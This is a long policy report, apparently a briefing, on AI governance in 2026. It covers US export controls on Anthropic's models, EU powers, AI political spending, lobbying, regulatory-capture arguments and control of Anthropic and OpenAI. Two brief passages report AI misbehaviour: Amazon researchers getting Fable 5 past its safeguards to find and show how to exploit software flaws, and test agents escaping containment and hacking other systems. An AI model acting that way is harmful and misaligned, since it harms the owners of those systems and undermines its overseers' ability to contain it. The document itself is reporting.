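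The Commerce Department had required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any foreign person. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement was new in treating a model itself, rather than its source code or trained parameters, as controlled technology, and in treating its use over the internet as an export. The department had told companies in three earlier opinions that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

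The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the findings with senior officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that much weaker models could reproduce the demonstration, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Amazon, as Anthropic's shareholder and supplier, had a great deal to lose if the government acted harshly, so its warning is some evidence that a financial tie does not always stop a company from reporting a safety problem.

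On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic trained a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

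Allied governments protested the US export controls on Anthropic but had little to bargain with. The European Commission said emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Hospitals, banks and government researchers in Britain had already built Fable 5 into their work, The Next Web reported. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned about depending on a single provider.

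At their summit that week, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme under which approved countries or companies could use advanced American models. An Emirati official told Axios that partners should help set the controls instead of having them imposed. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) called the episode a step towards normalising such cut-offs. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) notes that rival French politicians and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders all called for AI sovereignty.

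The disruption was short, and Americans lost the models too, but Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity* that it made a theoretical dependence real. They think few countries can train frontier models, because two countries control about 90% of the computing power and frontier costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend that other countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, share capacity with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve.

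That reserve has limits for cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American test in which China's Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller gap.

Allies have some leverage through Korean memory chips and the chip-printing machines made by the Dutch company ASML, but withholding either would hurt their own companies first.

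### Europe's powers over the labs

Europe's main leverage is its market. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has let the Commission inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so if it earns another $17 billion in the last quarter, the largest possible fine based on that year would be:

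3% × ($33.2 billion + $17 billion) ≈ $1.5 billion

That is about eight days of revenue at its recent rate. Losing its European customers would cost far more, but a ban would also take the model away from the Europeans who use it.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their test agents had escaped and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Some lawyers think the Act exempts such testing as research, which would mean the Commission can regulate a model under the Act only once it is on sale.

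The Commission would also be investigating a company from which it has sought access to Mythos. A Commission spokesperson told Axios in July that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". An investigation would test that position, especially if Washington treated it as an attack on an American company.

### A joint project with allies

One proposal would give allies a share in frontier development. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a public-private partnership led by the United States and open to its allies. It would start with a pilot project, receive more funding if the pilot went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Members would get access to advanced chips, which a separate agreement would deny to countries without approved regulation of their own.

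Belfield thinks such a project could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by technology companies or a single state. A joint project without close competitors could delay a training run without losing customers. It could also pay for better security. The research organisation RAND has proposed five security levels, and no lab in 2024 met the third, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Belfield projects that the largest training run of 2030 could need hundreds of billions of dollars and five gigawatts of power, as much as the whole planned campus in Abu Dhabi.

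Belfield acknowledges that the argument depends on computing power remaining the main source of progress. If Chinese labs can stay a few months behind with a small fraction of the chips, a joint project would still have a close competitor. China might also see the project as a bid for dominance and race harder. Belfield's plan ends in agreements with adversaries, but those would be hard to reach once the project was far ahead.

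The drawback of a single project is that it would concentrate power. It would raise the concentration index for the labs' computing use from about 2,200 to the maximum of 10,000. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it could survive on other customers, and the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. If there were only one project, no rival lab could refuse an order from whoever controlled it or expose its mistakes by doing better.

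Allied votes could limit that control, but only if the United States accepted them. In June 2026 it cut off its closest allies' access without consulting them. An ally that contributed money and electricity would reasonably want a guarantee that this would not happen again. To provide one, the United States would have to give up some of its sole control over access.

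## How do the companies and their investors try to shape AI law?

AI companies and their investors try to influence American law through elections, lobbying, hiring and published proposals, but they don't all want the same laws. In elections, they mainly use super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and allied non-profits ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

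### The rival networks

Leading the Future, a network launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. It has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. It has raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks official filings. Four people gave $75 million (93%) of that. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. The network says that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong", according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*.

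Public First, its main opponent, wants stronger safeguards and opposes preemption until federal rules are strong enough to replace the state ones. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, lead its party arms. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes Anthropic as the network's main funder. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a non-profit in the network that doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic (2026) says that neither of its two donations can be used to influence an election. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed this restriction only after a reporter asked whether the first gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

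Anthropic's restricted $40 million still helps Public First's election work. Under the usual reading of the tax rules, a non-profit of this kind must keep political activity below half of its spending. If Public First Action spent $80 million, it could put nearly $40 million into elections and use Anthropic's money for the rest. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group said in June it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given only $20 million by then, so most of the money came from donors the public can't identify. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC in the second quarter.

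Anthropic's employees face no such restriction. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave $1 million to the network's super PACs, and five members of Anthropic's technical staff together gave about $2.15 million more.

Meta put $45 million into its own national political committee and $20 million into another for California, but both were dormant in June 2026, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Two smaller Meta committees worked on state races in Texas and Illinois. Together, Meta's committees had spent only about $1.9 million.

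### The races

Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future spent $37.6 million of that, and Public First spent at least $23.3 million.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.2 million against Alex Bores, about $19 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
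| South Carolina Senate | About $5 million from Leading the Future for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost to Annie Andrews |
| Illinois 2nd District, Democratic primary | $1.4 million from Leading the Future for Jesse Jackson Jr. | Jackson lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques won the primary but lost in November |
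| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, $612,000 from the Guardrails Alliance against her in the autumn | Buckhout lost to Don Davis |

Most of the sums for the last three races come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Technology workers fund the Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that favours strong regulation.

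Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more to defeat him than on any other race. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher won with 39% of the vote and then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. He told the companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". In October he endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

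It is also unclear how much the AI money affected the result. Lasher was the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, had put $10 million into supporting him.

### What a win or a loss can show

By July, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose primaries were over had won, according to a count that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu published. Every candidate Public First had backed except Bores had won too. But both networks often backed favourites. If each of those 26 candidates had a 95% chance of winning anyway, about 25 would have won without any help:

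26 × 0.95 = 24.7

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how misleading such a record can be. Candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The AI networks mostly avoided close contests in the autumn. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

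Losses are also hard to interpret, because nobody can observe how the same election would have gone without the money. Graham might have lost by more without the advertising, and 2026 was a bad year for Republicans generally.

The spending may also influence politicians who never face an attack advert. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs are partly sending a signal to other politicians. No table of results will count a legislator who quietly drops a bill for fear of $8 million in adverts. The signal from Bores's race was mixed, though, because sponsoring an AI law also brought him $19 million of support and national attention.

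Politicians' actions in office are better evidence, and so far they give little sign that Leading the Future is succeeding. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) notes that the network even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. That may have earned some goodwill, but it seems a poor way to discourage regulation.

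Some of Leading the Future's donors have lost interest. The Brockmans dropped a second $25 million donation that the group had announced, and Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that the group had become a distraction for them (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Leading the Future raised nothing in the third quarter. OpenAI employees had criticised Brockman's gift, and some later pooled more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance. Pressure from OpenAI staff seems to have hurt Leading the Future more than any election result had by then.

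### The data-centre ballots

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on restricting their construction. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Leading the Future had set up a committee called Building the Future to support candidates who favoured data centres, but the committee began advertising only in mid-October. Graham, the candidate it helped in South Carolina, lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

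According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), anger over data centres also helped the Democrats win control of Congress. But people who vote against a noisy data centre nearby do not necessarily support testing frontier models, and a company that loses in one county can try another.

### Lobbying

Companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. Meta reported $24.4 million in 2024 and about $26.3 million in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet each spend well over $10 million a year, and Microsoft spends about $10 million. The labs started out spending much less, but their spending has grown quickly. OpenAI's rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same years, Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to about $3.1 million.

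In 2025 the two labs together spent less on federal lobbying than Leading the Future spent against Bores. The large companies' totals cover everything they lobby about, including privacy, taxes and children's safety, so the totals are a poor measure of AI lobbying alone. They also exclude private contact, such as a chief executive's dinner with the president, which may matter more than formal lobbying.

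### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the freeze to federal broadband money. Many state officials from both parties objected, and an attempt to compromise on a five-year freeze failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That autumn, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

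Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws, though not those on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act later that month.

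Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national law in November 2026. Hashim thinks one part of its position, overriding state laws without putting an equivalent federal standard in their place, has become untenable because voters want regulation. From January a federal law will need support from Democrats as well as Trump's signature. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, then told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...*

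Public First and Leading the Future could strike a bargain, since Public First would accept federal preemption of state AI laws in return for strong federal rules. They disagree about how strong those rules must be and whether they must come before preemption. Rogelberg writes that a slow Congress favours Leading the Future. Delay does hold off strict federal rules, but it also leaves in force the state laws that the network wants to override.

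### Moving between industry and government

Former staff of Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are the largest donors to Leading the Future, have also joined the Trump administration. They include Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner who became a White House adviser on AI in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, came from Scale AI, which prepares training data for the labs.

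David Sacks joined the White House in 2025 as a special government employee, which let him work up to 130 days a year and keep his job at Craft Ventures, his investment firm. A criminal law normally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The White House gave Sacks waivers for cryptocurrency and AI, reasoning that he had sold or was selling many of his holdings and that the rest were unlikely to influence him. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that he still had stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman denied that he had a conflict of interest.

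Anthropic hired two former Biden administration officials in 2025. Elizabeth Kelly had been the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra had worked on technology at the National Security Council. Federal law generally stops senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but they can advise a new employer privately from the first day. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, became a part-time adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, on condition that he not lobby the British government until two years after he left office.

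Some people work for a technology company and the government at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's product chief.

### What the labs ask for

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

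Amodei called for a slowdown in September and proposed a law for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training runs. After building a much stronger model, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, though he has delayed some of Anthropic's own training.

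Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, from The Next Web, reports that their suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text.

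Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This training could make a model much better at difficult tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

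### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its leading companies. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it, and he made the same charge against Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*.

Sacks's argument is strongest on the testing rules. Much of the cost of risk assessments, outside tests and strong security is the same whatever a company earns. If they cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.07% of its revenue on them, at its third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, while a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%. A newcomer might give up or sell itself to a larger rival.

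An exemption can remove most of that burden, and Amodei's plan covers only frontier labs. He had answered the charge in 2025 by pointing out that California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He added that Anthropic sells to many start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them. This answers the charge well for start-ups that build on other companies' models, but less well for a new frontier lab, which could cross the threshold long before it made a profit.

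The waiting period would restrict Anthropic itself. Raschka estimates that its lead over the best Chinese model is only about three months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of it if Chinese labs didn't also wait. The effect among American labs is less clear. If all of them had to wait, the leader would have less reason to fear being overtaken by another, and that fear is one of the competitive pressures that a cartel removes.

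The power to block training would also affect the most advanced labs first. But it would give officials a lot of discretion, and a company with former colleagues in government might find it easier to get approval. OpenAI's proposed limits would likewise bind OpenAI before smaller labs, but the company has studied its proposed measure closely, and a limit based on perplexity would favour whichever lab improved its models most without lowering perplexity.

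The charge of self-interest fits some of Anthropic's other requests better. The company wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against distillation, both of which would hold back Chinese competitors while placing little burden on Anthropic. There are also security arguments for these policies. Self-interest doesn't distinguish the two sides, because preemption would benefit the companies Andreessen Horowitz invests in.

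The voluntary White House accord lets the companies set the standards and choose the auditors. This is closer to the textbook definition of regulatory capture than Amodei's plan is, yet Sacks praised the companies that signed the accord.

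## Can investors override a lab's safety commitments?

The White House accord lets companies write their own safety standards, so it matters who can change them later. Outside investors mostly can't change them by voting. At the leading American labs, founders or a non-profit hold most of the formal power, and the cloud companies that own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic can't choose the directors. These companies have more influence when a lab needs their money, chips or goodwill, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023.

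### Who controls each lab

| Lab | Largest owners | Who controls shareholder votes | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, the seven co-founders about 10% | The co-founders, with 50.1% | A trust chooses three of seven directors alone and a fourth with consent; shareholders choose three |
| OpenAI | Microsoft about 27%, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation 26% (October 2025) | The Foundation, on the choice of directors | The Foundation appoints and can remove every director |
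| Google DeepMind | Alphabet owns all of it | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of Alphabet's votes | Alphabet's shareholders, so in effect Page and Brin |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta owns all of it | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of Meta's votes | Meta's shareholders, so in effect Zuckerberg |
| xAI | SpaceX owns all of it | Elon Musk, with well over half of SpaceX's votes | In effect Musk |

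Zuckerberg, Page and Brin own super-voting shares, which carry ten votes each. An investor who thinks Meta is too careless or too cautious can complain or sell their shares but can't outvote Zuckerberg.

A lab inside a larger company also has little protection against its parent. The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, and that Google turned them down in 2021. xAI started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. CNBC found that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing the change.

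### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's commercial company. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he would run it badly. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the effect on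 the public.

The law allows directors to give up profit for safety but doesn't require them to put safety first. A board that considered all three interests and then released a risky model could well have met its duty.

Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balance. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can, and they need at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, a 2% stake would have cost about $19 billion. At the listing price, an investor needs only:

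$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares

The listing therefore gave many more investors the right to sue, including charities and small funds. They would still find it hard to win. A court will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and chose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. An investor could also use the same right to argue that Anthropic had given up too much profit.

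No company of this size has tested the public benefit corporation form. The listed examples that Ortutay mentions, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the software developer Veeva, are far smaller. Sarah Kreps of Cornell told her that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic added a second safeguard in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, and no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors they can elect grew over time and as Anthropic raised money, and the Trust has had four of the seven board seats since February 2026.

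The Trust only partly controls one of those four seats. It nominates the director but can't appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. If the three directors whom the Trust chooses alone wanted to stop a release and the three whom shareholders choose wanted to go ahead, that director would have the deciding vote.

The Trust doesn't run the company either. Anthropic's prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise managers and choose directors. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to let the board decide whether to release a dangerous model.

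Much depends on who the trustees are. They serve renewable one-year terms and choose their successors by majority vote, and Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones. The current trustees are a health-charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat has been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust to become Anthropic's head of global affairs. Nobody has suggested he did anything improper, but a trustee who might later work for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

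The founders' power comes from a single Class F share, which a company owned by all seven of them holds. It has 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the three directors outside the Trust's control, and no claim on profits. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. He reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so there are roughly 17 billion in all. The founders' share of the ownership is therefore:

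7 × 240 million ÷ 17 billion ≈ 10%

The founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. That would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, but their Class N shares have no vote except where the law requires one. The other suppliers that bought shares at the listing also received Class N stock. If Amazon and Google sell their shares to an unrelated buyer, the shares gain votes. But those votes come out of the 49.9% that ordinary shareholders split, so even someone who bought both stakes couldn't outvote the founders.

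In its 2023 description of the Trust, Anthropic said that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but it didn't publish how large that majority had to be. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from October 2026, found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. Later that month, Anthropic published trust and founder agreements with its prospectus, according to Rijo.

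After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees other than the founders receive a new Class E stock that carries votes only on certain matters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had said the plan would give them tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. An employee who joins a competitor loses the stock. If Mowshowitz is right, Amazon and Google can't dismantle the Trust, Anthropic's main independent check, but the founders it is supposed to check can do so with enough support from employees.

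### OpenAI's board in November 2023

Legal control of a lab can mean little in practice, as events at OpenAI showed in 2023. A non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote on the non-profit's board. On 17 November four of the six directors used their legal power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard about the decision only shortly before the public did.

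Within three days Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, who had resigned in protest, to lead a new AI team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. In the letter, they said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. The employees also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

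Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the data centres OpenAI used. If the directors had refused to give way, they might have kept control of a company with hardly any staff while its former employees continued their work at Microsoft, where the non-profit would have had no authority. Altman returned as chief executive within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

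An outside review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the dismissal. Microsoft and the staff therefore didn't overturn a safety decision, but they could have made the same threat if the directors had been trying to stop a dangerous model. The board had told the staff very little about its reasons, and they might have reacted differently if it had pointed to a specific danger. Employees can also push a lab towards caution, as OpenAI's did when they criticised Brockman's political donations.

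### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware and California to reorganise in October 2025. Delaware had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California had authority because OpenAI has its headquarters and charitable assets there. Both attorneys general agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions.

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security issues. On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the two.

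Many people sit on both the Foundation's board and the company's. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for these directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Jennings required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not serve on the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was the first. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, and attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

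These reforms fix some of what went wrong in 2023. Directors who block a release can now cite a written rule and ask two state governments to support them. Kolter and Christiano can hear the company's discussions without answering to its shareholders. But Altman, or someone he designates, still ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to be willing to overrule him.

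None of the conditions can stop employees from leaving. OpenAI now employs far more people than in 2023 and rents computing power from several companies, so Microsoft would find it harder to take over the whole operation. But Microsoft still has its licence to OpenAI's models, and the threat of losing a few dozen leading researchers might be enough to put pressure on the board. Microsoft's 27% stake gives it no power to appoint directors, and it had none in 2023 either.

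Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company and Altman for $150 billion over its move away from its original non-profit form. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, according to Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The verdict left the new structure in place. The attorneys general are now the main outsiders who can hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, and both are elected politicians with many other cases.

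### Who can enforce the safeguards, and who can change them

| Safeguard | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's duty to weigh its public purpose | Shareholders with at least $2 million of stock, in court | By default in Delaware, the board and a majority of shareholder votes; the founders have 50.1% |
| The Trust's power to choose Anthropic's directors | The trustees; also the company and some large, long-standing shareholders | Before the listing, a large majority of shareholders; now the founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
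| The Foundation's power to choose OpenAI's directors | The Foundation's board; the attorneys general | The Foundation would have to agree, and OpenAI must warn the attorneys general |
| The safety committee's power to halt an OpenAI release | The committee; the attorneys general | The Foundation's board chooses the members, but removing the power would break OpenAI's agreement with California |
| OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions | The attorneys general | OpenAI can't drop it without breaking its conditions with Delaware |
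| Published safety policies at all five labs | Managers and boards; California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own policy | Managers or the board, with no shareholder vote |

A charter can demand more than Delaware's default vote. Stokel-Walker reports that changes to Anthropic's structure need substantial agreement from several parties.

Safety policies are the easiest safeguards to change. They set out which tests a model must pass and what happens if it fails, and a company can rewrite them without asking its shareholders. Most of the other safeguards protect someone's right to choose directors, so they help only if those directors notice a weaker policy and object.

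### Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each on 19 November 2026, for about $81 billion. It was the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). A private sale to suppliers and extra shares that the banks had an option to buy brought the total to nearly $120 billion. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

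Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that holders of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. It also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, because one holder has more than half the votes. Nasdaq doesn't require such companies to have a majority of independent directors or to leave nominations to independent directors.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had tried to sound like a normal company in the prospectus and had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By his account, it told investors that most of its proposals for slowing AI development would work only if the whole industry adopted them, and that using AI to improve AI was essential to keeping up with rivals. An investor who bought shares on that basis would have little reason to expect Anthropic to slow down alone.

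Critics of the listing worry about pressure from quarterly results. Shareholders can't remove the founders, but they can sell their shares, and a lower share price would make employees poorer and new shares less useful for raising money or hiring. Anthropic's share price fell below $83 within a week, Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December, it was about 45% above the offer price, according to another Fortune article.

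In between, Amodei had announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Investors evidently didn't punish the company much for it. But six weeks is a short delay, and share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence about how investors would react to a longer one.

Suppliers have a different kind of power because their contracts attach conditions to Anthropic's funding. Suppose Anthropic missed its revenue targets because it held back a seemingly dangerous model for six months. Google could withhold up to $10 billion of financing, and Anthropic would still owe its minimum payments for computing. It would owe nothing to public shareholders, whose shares would fall in value.

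The listing made Anthropic better able to survive such a delay. It brought in $12.5 billion that Google and AMD had previously promised only on conditions. Anthropic owed about $70.7 billion on its commitments in the twelve months after September. At that rate, the proceeds of the sale would last:

$117 billion ÷ $70.7 billion ≈ 1.65 years, or about 20 months

This leaves out the company's revenue and other cash, its other costs, and any rise in the yearly payments. Zinner notes that the suppliers' contract rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

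For the next year or two, public shareholders have probably made Anthropic less dependent on a few suppliers. The effect will fade if Anthropic spends the money on even larger commitments. Gadinis expects listing to help in another way, because investors will ask the company more questions and it will have to answer some of them.

### Bostrom's open-investment model

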